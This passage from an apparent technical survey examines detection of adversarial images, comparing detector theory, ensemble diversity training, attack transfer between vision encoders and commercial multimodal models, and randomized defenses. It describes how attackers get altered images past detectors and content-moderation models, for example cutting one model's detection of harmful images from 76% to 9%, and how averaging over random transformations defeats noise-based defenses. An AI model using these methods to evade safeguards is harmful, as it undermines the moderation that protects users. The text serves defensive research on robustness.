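The results reported for some recent detectors are easily consistent with the theorem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, add a second network, the verifier, to a fixed classifier and reject an input when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. This is a disagreement rule with two modules. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the classifier has 92.98% clean accuracy, the false alarm rate is 5.55%, and 57.23% of successful attacks designed around the detector get past it. By Tramèr's sum, robust accuracy with rejection is about 30%. This may be too high, because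 each attack had to aim for an assigned wrong label, and attacking would be easier with a free choice of label. By this estimate, the best single classifier has much higher robust accuracy at the same budget without rejecting anything.

Their experiments also show that the alarm's robustness comes from what is effectively adversarial training. The verifier is trained to give images made to fool both networks their original labels. Without this step, the share of attacks that got past the alarm rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. A second network with its own weights was almost useless as a check until it had learned to classify altered images correctly.

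*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports much larger gains from a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, the detector raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% for one adversarially trained classifier, and from 6.84% to 77.44% for a much weaker one. The second result implies that a network that nearly always fails at the full budget can be used to build a classifier with 77.44% robust accuracy at half the budget. This is possible because the network may be far more robust at half the budget, but the result needs testing by independent attackers.

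### What the larger budget costs in practice

Chen and colleagues built a fast approximation of the detector in Tramèr's converse. Their system runs ten steps of projected gradient descent from the input and rejects it if the label changes along the way. They set the search distance to about 1.4/255 so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly.

The best version reached 57.1% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 against attacks designed for it. A network that had the same kind of adversarial training but rejected low-confidence inputs instead reached 50.0%. At 16/255, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%.

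The gain is modest partly because the search distance is short. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of the converse for two-class tasks. If a detector rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary, where δ is at most one half, its robust accuracy with rejection at ε is at least the classifier's robust accuracy at (1 − δ)ε. A search distance of 1.4/255 makes δ about 0.175, so the corresponding classifier budget is 6.6/255. Lowering that budget to 4/255 would require the system to search out to 4/255 and reject many more clean images.

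A smaller δ also lets the detector answer correctly after slight changes to an image. Suppose every clean image is at least three quarters of the budget from the boundary, and the detector rejects inputs within one quarter of the budget of the boundary. It then answers correctly after any change of up to half the budget, and after larger changes it either answers correctly or rejects.

### Where the theorem does not apply

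The classifier in Tramèr's proof is far too slow to use. Whenever f rejects an input, the classifier has to search a space with thousands of dimensions for an image that f accepts, and no known method can do this reliably for a deep network. The theorem therefore does not rule out that fast detection is easier than fast classification.

For some artificial tasks, it is hard to rule out that detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Tramèr notes that his theorem cannot extend this result to detectors, because a fast detector would imply only a slow classifier.

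Tramèr doubts that computing time is the main obstacle for ordinary photographs. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they train on and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data. His construction, which turns a robust detector into a robust classifier, needs no more training data than the original detector. It also uses its extra computation only after the input arrives, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

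There is some theoretical evidence that computation at test time can help. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input is provably more robust than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the task is generative, meaning that one input can have many correct answers. The experimental evidence is mixed. The paper cites experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when given more time to compute, but also a 2022 re-evaluation of defences that adapt at test time, none of which improved on fixed models.

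Disagreement between models is also weaker evidence of error when a task has many correct answers, since two correct captions of a photograph may differ. For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that either one attack fools every defender with sufficiently fewer resources, or one defence holds against every attacker with sufficiently fewer resources. Part of their defence flags inputs on which a second model disagrees with the published classifier, which works because each input has only one correct label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the answers.

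The theorem's proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A count of altered sensors obeys it, but the usual measure of a patch does not. Suppose the attacker may change one small square. If the attacker covers the top left corner and the search then changes a square in the bottom right, the result differs from the original in two distant squares, which no single small patch could produce. A detector that handles every one-patch attack may still fail on such an image. CrossCert's gap between detection and correct classification is therefore compatible with the theorem.

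Finally, Tramèr's score applies to an attacker who can find any misleading image within the budget. The alarm may do much better against an attacker who has only one of an ensemble's encoders, depending on how often an image made to mislead that encoder also misleads the others.

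## Whether different image encoders share the same weaknesses

An attack on one encoder misleads another only if the two share a weakness. Theory suggests that two properties limit this overlap, and experiments from 2026 measure it in the kinds of encoder that multimodal models use.

### Two properties that limit transfer

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove limits on how often one perturbation makes two models give the same wrong label. An alarm that compares the labels from two modules misses an attack when both modules give the same wrong label.

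The first property is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients. The second is smoothness, written β, which limits how fast a model's gradient can change as the input changes. A β of zero means the gradient is the same everywhere, so the loss is linear. When β is large, the direction that increases the loss fastest can change sharply within a short distance.

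The probability that both models give the attacker's chosen label is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean images, ℓ is the smallest loss either model has for the chosen label on any clean image, B is the largest size of either model's gradient, and ε is the budget, measured as a Euclidean distance. S is the highest similarity between the two models' gradients at any input and label. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive.

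The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. An attacker's best compromise is to perturb the image in the direction halfway between them, because no other direction aligns as well with both. For the same reason, fooling two linear classifiers whose gradients are at right angles takes a change 1.41 times as large as fooling one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much gradient alignment and smoothness each affect the limit on transfer. Suppose the two clean losses add up to 0.2, ℓ is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. With identical gradients, the limit is 8.0%. Gradients at right angles lower it only to 7.2%. If the models are less smooth, so that βε² is 2.5, the limit at right angles rises to 25%.

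The result also covers an attacker who targets both models at once. The theorem assumes that the attack fools the first model with some probability, but that probability doesn't appear in the limit, so it makes no difference how the attacker chose the perturbation. But the limit applies only when its denominator is positive. If an attacker can push one model's loss on the chosen label close to zero within the budget, εB must be at least about as large as ℓ, which makes the denominator negative when the gradients are at right angles. Ordinary networks are that easy to fool at the usual budgets, so the theorem gives no limit for them and can only help with models that are already fairly hard to fool individually.

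Yang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on transfer of the form C − k√(1 − S′), where C and k are positive constants that depend on the individual models and S′ is the lowest gradient similarity at any input. Two models with nearly parallel gradients everywhere must therefore share many attacks. This guarantee also weakens as the models become less smooth.

Two encoders can have dissimilar gradients at an input and still be fooled by the same small change, because a gradient describes only the input's immediate surroundings. For example, two decision boundaries could zigzag side by side, one turning left wherever the other turns right. They would be at right angles almost everywhere, yet a short step would cross both. Smooth boundaries cannot turn so sharply, so a difference between their gradients at one point persists over the distance an attacker can move the input.

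### Training networks to fail differently

Two years earlier, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, had worked on gradient similarity alone. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which they called gradient alignment loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)).

The sum runs over every pair of members, and gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the pixels. The formula is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, which would be slow to minimise directly. For two members, the ideal cosine is −1, where any small change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. Larger ensembles cannot reach −1 for every pair, and among five members at least one pair must have a cosine of −0.25 or more.

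The attacker knew the architecture and the training data but not the parameters, and attacked a separately trained five-member ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), an iterative attack with momentum left an ordinary ensemble with 10.2% accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. The diverse ensemble was less accurate on clean images, at 84.0% compared with 88.9%. At three times the budget, most of its advantage under attack disappeared, with 6.3% accuracy for the ordinary ensemble and 11.7% for the diverse one. Another defence, which trains on adversarial images made against other models, did better at the smaller budget, with 66.5% accuracy by itself and 74.1% with the diversity penalty added.

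DVERGE (2020) works on features instead of gradients. It builds on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. For example, the method alters a picture of a cat until one member's internal features resemble those it produces for a truck, then trains the other members to still classify the picture as a cat. This teaches them to ignore the patterns that misled the first member. Yang and colleagues describe this as essentially adversarial training.

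The paper's training method, also called TRS, adds two penalties. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients, which pushes the gradients towards right angles. Using the absolute value also penalizes opposite gradients, because two models with opposite gradients would contradict each other. The second penalty is the size of the largest gradients near each training image, which the method finds with a search much like an attacker's. Keeping gradients small throughout that neighbourhood makes the models smoother.

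The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has every member's parameters. Budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 are about 2.5/255 and 5/255.

| Training method | One step, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment loss | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradients at right angles only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right angles, and small gradients at the training images | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
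| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The third row is what the zigzag picture predicts. Gradients at right angles stopped more than half of the one-step attacks, which follow the gradient at the starting point, and none of the attacks that could change direction along the way. (Adaptive diversity promotion kept 9.0% and 0.1% in the two 50-step tests.)

It is unclear how much of TRS's success comes from diversity. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the similarity penalty, although both were important. Smoothness is a property of each individual network, and a network with small gradients is harder to attack regardless of which other networks are in the ensemble. Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network did better at 8/255 than TRS did at 5/255.

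A later re-test, *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022), lowered the figures further. It found that adding up the members' gradients can weaken an attack when those gradients are very different. Its own attack adjusts each member's weight as it runs, and reduced most of the ensemble defences tested to zero or nearly zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.02. The figures in the last column of the table are therefore best read as upper limits.

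These tests score the ensemble's combined answer. For an alarm, it is more informative to know how well attacks transfer between members, which Yang and colleagues also measured by attacking one member at a time and trying the result on the others. Of the ensembles they compared, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer at a budget of 0.04. The ensemble trained with gradient alignment loss did not, even though that loss penalises almost the same quantity as TRS's first term.

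### Attacks across encoder families

The networks in those experiments were small and had the same training data. Encoders for multimodal models can differ much more. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built several versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model that passes an encoder's features through a small connecting network to a language model. The versions differed in their encoder:

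- CLIP, with no adversarial training.
- FARE, a copy of CLIP with further adversarial training on ImageNet. The training keeps its features close to CLIP's original ones, so that it can replace CLIP in existing models.
- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two encoders that had adversarial training on a huge collection of web images with captions, and then on ImageNet.

They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with several that people wrote for the same photograph. Shared words and phrases raise the score, and those that are rare in the dataset raise it more, so "skateboard" counts for much more than "a". Good captioning models score above 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, while a caption that shares nothing with the human ones scores about zero.

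The attacker tried to make the caption as wrong as possible, without aiming for any particular description. The table shows the scores at 8/255. Each row is the encoder the attacker used, and each column is the encoder in the model that then captioned the images. The clean scores come from a separate test.

| Attack made on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.49 | 117.94 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
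| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

An attack that almost completely ruined the CLIP version's captions lowered the AdvXL-G version's score by less than one point. If a system had requested a caption from both, one would have described the photograph and the other something else entirely. This is about as favourable as an experiment could be to those who are optimistic about detecting attacks this way. All four versions used the same language model, and Malik and colleagues conclude that sharing it did little to help attacks transfer.

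They also report strong transfer between the two AdvXL encoders, but the numbers at this budget don't support that. An attack on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by about 15 points and FARE's by about 21, compared with 64 for AdvXL-H itself.

Attacks can also transfer in only one direction. Attacks on CLIP barely affected FARE, while attacks on FARE lowered CLIP's score by more than 80 points. A likely reason is that the attacks on CLIP used faint patterns that FARE had learned to ignore. An attack has to use stronger patterns to affect FARE, and those also affect CLIP. Measuring transfer between two encoders therefore requires attacking both, since testing only the attacks on CLIP could make this pair look almost independent.

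The table also includes no attacks from one undefended encoder to another, because three of its four encoders had adversarial training. A designer therefore can't use it to judge whether CLIP and another undefended encoder would make a useful pair.

### Joining two encoders in one model

Malik and colleagues then fed two encoders into the same language model and attacked the whole system directly, again at 8/255. They used a weaker version of the attack here, so the scores can't be compared with those above.

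| Encoders | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 8.36 |
| FARE | 117.94 | 46.66 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 75.58 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 10.88 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.79 | 49.29 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 77.09 |

Every pair of encoders was about as robust as its weaker member. For AdvXL-G and CLIP, this is probably because the language model had learned to rely mainly on CLIP's more detailed features, which an attacker could corrupt without changing AdvXL-G's. The model with both encoders captioned clean images about as well as the model with CLIP alone, which supports this explanation. The pair of robust encoders scored 1.5 points higher than AdvXL-G on COCO, but lost as much on another set of captions, and its average on three sets of questions about images was very slightly lower.

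This experiment tests fusion, though, not a disagreement rule that compares separate captions. An attacker can defeat a fused model by corrupting the features it relies on most. To get past a disagreement rule, the attacker has to make both encoders support the same false description, which is as hard as steering the more robust one. The score of 10.88 is therefore strong evidence against simply joining CLIP to a robust encoder, but not against comparing their captions.

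A separate test gives a rough idea of how hard that steering is. Malik and colleagues tried to force particular captions, such as "Please Reset Your Password", with 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack succeeded almost every time against CLIP, and usually against FARE at 8/255. It mostly failed against AdvXLCLIP-L, which is related to the AdvXL encoders and was adversarially trained on captioned web images but not on ImageNet. A detector that compares CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L might therefore resist an attacker who knows about both. However, the test covered only 25 photographs with three target captions each, and an attacker may not need to force such a specific caption.

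The system would also need a way to compare the two encoders' features. For a different purpose, Malik and colleagues trained a linear map from a robust encoder's features to CLIP's, so that each image's mapped features pointed in nearly the same direction as its CLIP features. With this map, the two AdvXL encoders could classify images by comparing them with CLIP's text descriptions, and they kept much of their robustness. Robust encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse. An alarm could use the same map and measure the angle between an image's CLIP features and its mapped features.

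False alarms might be the larger obstacle. On questions about text in photographs, with no attack, LLaVA scored 44.1% with CLIP and 24.3% with AdvXL-G. By the inequality from Hsu and colleagues, a gap of about 20 points means the two versions must give different answers to at least about a fifth of the questions. AdvXLCLIP-L comes much closer to CLIP, scoring 39.0% against 42.9% in a comparison that used a lighter form of training. Improving the robust encoder's accuracy on unattacked images may reduce false alarms more than adding a third encoder would.

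### Three CLIP models and ten commercial ones

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They used three public CLIP models to alter photographs so that other models would describe a different scene of the attacker's choice. They then tested the altered photographs on ten commercial multimodal models, which they had not had access to while preparing the attack. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. On fourteen other widely used models, the average was 81.7%.

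Nie and colleagues had each model describe both the altered photograph and an image of the target scene. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. This test is fairly lenient, but the attack also reduced accuracy on specific questions about the original photographs, from an average of 60.7% to 16.1% across six commercial models.

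GPT-5.4 accepted the false scene 77.2% of the time, Claude 4.6 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 80.9%. These rates are reported separately, but they limit how well an alarm triggered by disagreement between the models could work. Even if the models' failures overlapped as little as possible, all three would accept the false scene for at least 39.7% of the images. The figure would be 51% if the failures were independent, and higher if the models tended to fail on the same images. An alarm built from these three models, each from a different company, would therefore miss a large share of attacks from someone who had none of the three.

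Content moderation gives a starker example because the only answers are safe and unsafe. Nie and colleagues altered images of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and other shocking material. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A system that flagged an image whenever either model did would detect at most 10.1% of the altered images.

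Attack success falls considerably with a smaller perturbation budget. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, the rates for GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 were 52%, 40% and 53%. With these rates, it is possible that no image fools all three models. If their failures were independent, about 11% of images would fool all three. Nobody has reported the actual figure, which would be easy to measure and more useful for judging disagreement alarms than another average.

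Measured transfer also depends on how strong the attack is. Two earlier methods that used the same three CLIP models averaged success rates of 36.2% and 44.0% on the ten commercial models, while two others that used different sets of public encoders averaged 2.1% and 0.6%. Against GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 29.1% with the oldest method that used these three models to 77.2% with the new one. A designer who had tested an ensemble with the older attack would have greatly overestimated how independent its members were.

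More reasoning by the target model didn't help either. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. If the encoder has already encoded the image as a street market, further reasoning is unlikely to recover what the original photograph showed.

The two 2026 studies are compatible, though their results seem to conflict. Malik and colleagues tested attacks made against CLIP on adversarially trained encoders. They used half the perturbation budget that Nie and colleagues did, and their attack was not designed to transfer. As far as outsiders know, the encoders in commercial models have had no comparable adversarial training. An attack that only has to make a caption wrong can do so in many ways, whereas Nie and colleagues pushed each photograph towards the meaning of a real scene, which any competent encoder has to represent somehow.

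### Common ancestry or convergence

One possible reason that three CLIP models are so informative about GPT-5.4's weaknesses is that commercial models contain CLIP or something descended from it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many multimodal models are built on ready-made encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses. Companies do not usually disclose their encoders, so a customer who buys models from three suppliers cannot tell whether they share an encoder.

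Encoders may also come to resemble each other without a common ancestor. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become larger and more capable, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even if they differ in architecture or training objective, because they are all modelling the same world. If the researchers are right, encoders will become less diverse in this way as they improve.

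Nie and colleagues offer an explanation along these lines, based on a measure called centred kernel alignment. Take 1,000 images and write each model's features for them as the rows of a table, X for one model and Y for the other, with every column shifted to average zero. The score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two models place the same images close together and the same images far apart. Rotating or rescaling one model's features leaves it unchanged, so it can compare encoders whose feature vectors live in unrelated spaces.

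Nie and colleagues used this measure to compare the last five layers of two CLIP models with those of two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The most similar layers were often slightly before the last one. Earlier attacks had used only the final layer, where features are more specific to each model. When Nie and colleagues used the wider set of late layers and left out another component of their method, the average success rate on six commercial models was 71.2%, compared with 59.8% without the wider set.

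The comparison is reasonable evidence that shared structure helps attacks transfer, but weaker evidence of convergence. It did not include the commercial models, whose features are not public. LLaVA models normally use a CLIP encoder, so their resemblance to CLIP is partly built in.

Two encoders can agree on clean images and still respond differently to altered ones. FARE was trained to keep its features close to CLIP's, yet attacks on CLIP hardly affected it. CKA compares where two encoders place a set of images, whereas transfer depends on how those positions move when someone changes the pixels. Testing the account by Stevinson and colleagues, in which transfer follows from similar overlaps between features, would require a measure of that movement.

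In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to make images that would cause models to comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were made on but rarely on others, even others with the same image encoder. They partly worked on other models only when the models were nearly identical, such as two training stages of the same model.

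This probably reflects a difference in what the attacker wants. To make a model describe a street as a market, an attacker only has to imitate the features of a market, and those features must mean roughly the same thing in every model that can describe markets. A jailbreak has to exploit how one particular language model reacts to unusual features, and there is no reason for another model to react the same way. If so, comparing several multimodal models may be a better defence against images that hijack a model's behaviour than against images that misrepresent a scene. No one seems to have tested this defence against both kinds of image side by side.

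### Which differences have been shown to matter

Adversarial training has the best evidence for reducing the transfer of attacks between encoders. FARE has the same architecture as CLIP and started from CLIP's weights, so the adversarial training is the main difference between them, and it was enough to block nearly all transfer from CLIP to FARE. It protects the robust encoder from attacks built against the ordinary one, but an attacker who has the robust encoder can still mislead both.

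Whether encoders share an origin also seems to matter. FARE and AdvXL-G are both robust encoders, but at 8/255 an attack on FARE lowered CLIP's score by 82 points, while an attack on AdvXL-G lowered it by 13. FARE is a modified copy of CLIP, whereas AdvXL-G was trained separately from the start. The two also differ in other ways, including size, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The result is consistent with the SHIELD experiments, where networks trained from scratch were harder to fool at the same time than networks that all started from one pretrained model.

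The evidence on training data and training objective is harder to interpret. Under Malik and colleagues' strongest attack at 8/255, a robust encoder trained only on ImageNet scored 11.3 and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 53.1. They attribute the difference to adversarial training on images with captions. But the ImageNet encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data, and the comparison measures each encoder's own robustness, not whether they share weaknesses. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues give good reason to expect encoders trained on different data to share fewer weaknesses. Researchers could test this directly by training several encoders that differ only in their data and attacking each one in turn.

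Differences in architecture alone seem to offer little protection. Nie and colleagues tested 24 models from many companies, with widely varying designs and sizes. Attacks built using three CLIP models misled all but one of them more than 60% of the time at 16/255. The exception was Seed 2.0, which was misled 49.2% of the time, compared with at most 23.4% for earlier methods. Different random starting weights seem to offer even less protection, judging by how well the high-confidence attack transferred among the networks that Steinberg and Munro trained.

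The most defensible pair of encoders to choose now is an ordinary one and a robust one with a separate origin. The robust encoder will probably provide most of the protection against an attacker who has access to both. The ordinary encoder is useful mainly for reading fine detail in clean images and for detecting attackers who don't know about the robust one.

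## Whether randomness denies the attacker a fixed target

An attacker who has every encoder in a system can test an altered image against all of them and keep adjusting it until their outputs agree. This is harder if the system makes a random choice after the image arrives, because the attacker cannot know that choice in advance. Designers have tried this in two ways, by altering the image at random and by randomly choosing which network produces the output.

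### Comparing random copies of the image

A system can resize the image by a random amount, add noise to it, or apply a random mixture of blurring, colour changes and compression. To detect adversarial inputs, it makes several randomly altered copies, runs the network on each and counts how many receive the most common label. For example, it might make ten copies and accept a label only if at least eight of them receive it.

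How well this works depends on how often the attacker's change still produces the chosen wrong label on a random copy. If it does so on half of all possible copies, it will succeed on at least eight out of ten only about 5% of the time. If it does so on 95% of possible copies, it will get through almost 99% of the time. The attacker can also send the same image again, which generates new random copies. At a success rate of about 5%, 20 attempts give roughly a two in three chance of getting through at least once, although most of the failed attempts would set off the alarm and somebody might notice.

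To find a change that survives most draws, the attacker doesn't need to predict any of them. It is enough to know what kinds of random change the system makes. At every step the attacker draws n random transformations T₁ to Tₙ and lowers the average loss for the wrong label t,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Tᵢ(x + δ), t).

An attacker can average the gradient over many randomly drawn copies of the defense, a method called expectation over transformation. Each copy's gradient has a part that all the copies share and a part that depends on the particular draw. Averaging n copies keeps the shared part and shrinks the draw-specific part by a factor of the square root of n, so 100 copies reduce it to about a tenth. Each step of the attack then needs about 100 times as much computation, which slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and Wagner used a similar method in 2017 to beat the dropout detector, attacking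 several sampled versions of its network at once.

An attack that averages gradients over random copies can fail because its gradient estimates are too noisy for it to make progress, in which case an attacker who uses more computation will succeed. It can also fail because no change within the budget works on most copies, in which case the defence is sound. A failed attack looks the same in both cases, and researchers studying random defences have often mistaken the first for the second.

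In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identified randomness as one of several ways a defence can spoil an attacker's gradients without removing the adversarial inputs. Its attacks, which averaged gradients over many random draws, defeated a defence that randomly resized and padded images and another that randomly switched off parts of the network. Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 with BaRT, which applies a random selection of many transformations in a random order. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attack used in BaRT's original tests was ineffective and had probably overstated its robustness. They then tuned a defence of this kind as well as they could and defeated it with an attack that reduced the noise in the gradient estimates.

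Gao and colleagues made a more general criticism the same year. They found that many random defences had too little randomness to stop even an ordinary gradient attack that did no averaging. They also described a trade-off that is hard to avoid. Random changes make a network less accurate on clean images, so designers train the network to ignore them. But a network that ignores the changes will also ignore them on an adversarial image, so the copies will agree on the wrong answer.

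### Noise in front of a multimodal model

A result from June 2026 looks more encouraging at first. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before passing them to LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Without the noise, their strongest attack at 8/255 had cut the model's average caption score on two datasets from 100.3 to 1.1. With it, the score under attack rose to a level they call comparable with robust models, and clean performance hardly changed. (The comparison is a loose one, since under the same attack FARE scored 13.0 and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 41.6.)

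The attacker in this test had the model's parameters but did not know what the system would do to the image. In a harder version, the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over noisy copies, using the same noise range as the system. The defence still recovered much of the lost performance. But Malik and colleagues warn that the gains do not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they recommend the noise only as a practical defence against attackers who know less. It isn't obvious how a fully adaptive attacker differs from one who averages over the right noise. Given what happened with BaRT, a reasonable guess is that the averaging attack could have been stronger, and that the warning deserves more weight than the recovery.

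One explanation of why noise helps is useful for designing an alarm. CLIP's features for adversarial images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with its features for the clean originals, and adding noise to the adversarial images raised this to 0.71. Noise also moved the features of adversarial images much further than those of clean images. An attack seems to push the image into a region where CLIP's features are unstable, and random noise tends to push it part of the way back.

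The distance that an image's features move under noise is almost a disagreement score. A system could encode the image with and without noise and raise an alarm if the two vectors differ too much. Both vectors come from the same network, so they can be compared directly, whereas the outputs of two different encoders would first need a common form. But feature squeezing works on the same principle, and He and colleagues defeated it by adding its score to the attack's objective. The same approach would probably work here.

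In the robust model that Malik and colleagues built by adversarial training, noise moved the features of clean and adversarial images by about the same amount, and the similarity to the clean original stayed near 0.95 with or without noise. A noise alarm would therefore have little to detect in a robust encoder. It works best on the encoder that is easiest to fool, so a system that pairs CLIP with a robust encoder should measure how far CLIP's features move.

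Randomness in the text did not help in the same way. Against the strongest attack, an ordinary CLIP-based model gained only marginally from either random characters or sentences before the question or a warning that the image might be adversarial.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over copies with Gaussian noise that CEAR uses, is one kind of random change for which we can prove that no small perturbation fools the classifier on most draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) explains that the noise drowns out the attacker's perturbation. The noisy copies of a clean image and those of a slightly altered one come from heavily overlapping distributions. No network can distinguish these distributions better than the overlap allows, which limits how much the perturbation can reduce the share of copies that receive the correct label.

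If the correct label wins on a share p of the noisy copies of the clean image, then after any change of Euclidean length r its share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, a change of length 0.25 can lower the share to 84% at worst, and a change of length 0.5 can lower it to 50%, beyond which a wrong label could win the vote. Setting the expression equal to one half gives the radius formula behind the CEAR certificates.

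The same inequality gives a guarantee for an alarm. Suppose the system accepts a label only if it wins on at least a share q of the noisy copies. A wrong label then needs a share of q, not merely more than half, and no change shorter than

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q))

can give it one. With p and q both at 97.7%, the radius doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. This is Tramèr's factor of two again, and it comes with the same cost. Every clean image whose correct label wins on fewer than 97.7% of the copies sets off a false alarm, and an image that only just passes will set one off after a very slight change.

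The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about this system, including the noise level and the threshold. The vote over many noisy copies protects the image, and secrecy adds little. Ahmadi and colleagues support this reading with a general procedure for turning a robust randomized classifier into one that uses no randomness when it runs. The procedure preserves the degree of robustness and any certificate, and in their experiments it made a randomized defence somewhat more robust. The resulting classifier also always gives the same image the same label, which helps if someone has to explain a decision afterwards.

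Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, note that before smoothing nobody had made a certified defence work on ImageNet. But smoothing makes the network classify very grainy images, since noise with σ = 0.25 moves a typical pixel value by about 64 of its 255 steps. The vote also takes many runs of the network. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, it takes about 300 copies to be 99.9% confident that the true share of copies with that label exceeds 97.7%, and about 6,900 to be equally confident that it exceeds 99.9%.

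The guarantee is also weak against the attacks that most concern designers of multimodal models. Suppose the correct label won on 99.9% of noisy copies. To certify the vote against a change of 8/255 to every pixel value, a Euclidean distance of about 12, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white. An alarm with an equally strict threshold would need about half as much noise, which would still destroy the picture. Smoothing is therefore a sound defence only against changes far smaller than those in the moon-landing photographs.

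### A random choice between two networks

Adding noise to the input can be seen as picking one network from an infinite collection, where each pattern of noise gives a slightly different network. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) draws this connection, but the method it proposes uses only two networks. For each image, the system picks one of them at random and gives its answer. Because only one network runs, the system has no second answer to compare and cannot flag an adversarial input. The method is still relevant here because it isolates how much an attacker loses by having to deal with two networks at once.

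*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a random choice can help. Half of all inputs are negative and sit at 0 on a line. The rest are positive and sit at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs positive only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of +½. Each is wrong on a quarter of unaltered inputs, and the attacker can make either one wrong on every input.

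If the system tosses a coin to decide which classifier answers, the attacker can still move a positive input to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. But a negative input has to move left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. Attacks on negative inputs therefore work half the time, and the overall error rate falls from 100% to 75%. An alarm that ran both classifiers and flagged any disagreement would catch every attack on the negative inputs, but it would also reject every unaltered positive input, since the classifiers always disagree about those.

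Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the system's probabilities gains nothing by randomizing too. They also prove that, if both sides may randomize, the best error rate the designer can guarantee is the same whether the designer or the attacker commits to a strategy first. A designer who has found the best probabilities therefore loses nothing by publishing them. Only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret until the attacker has sent the image.

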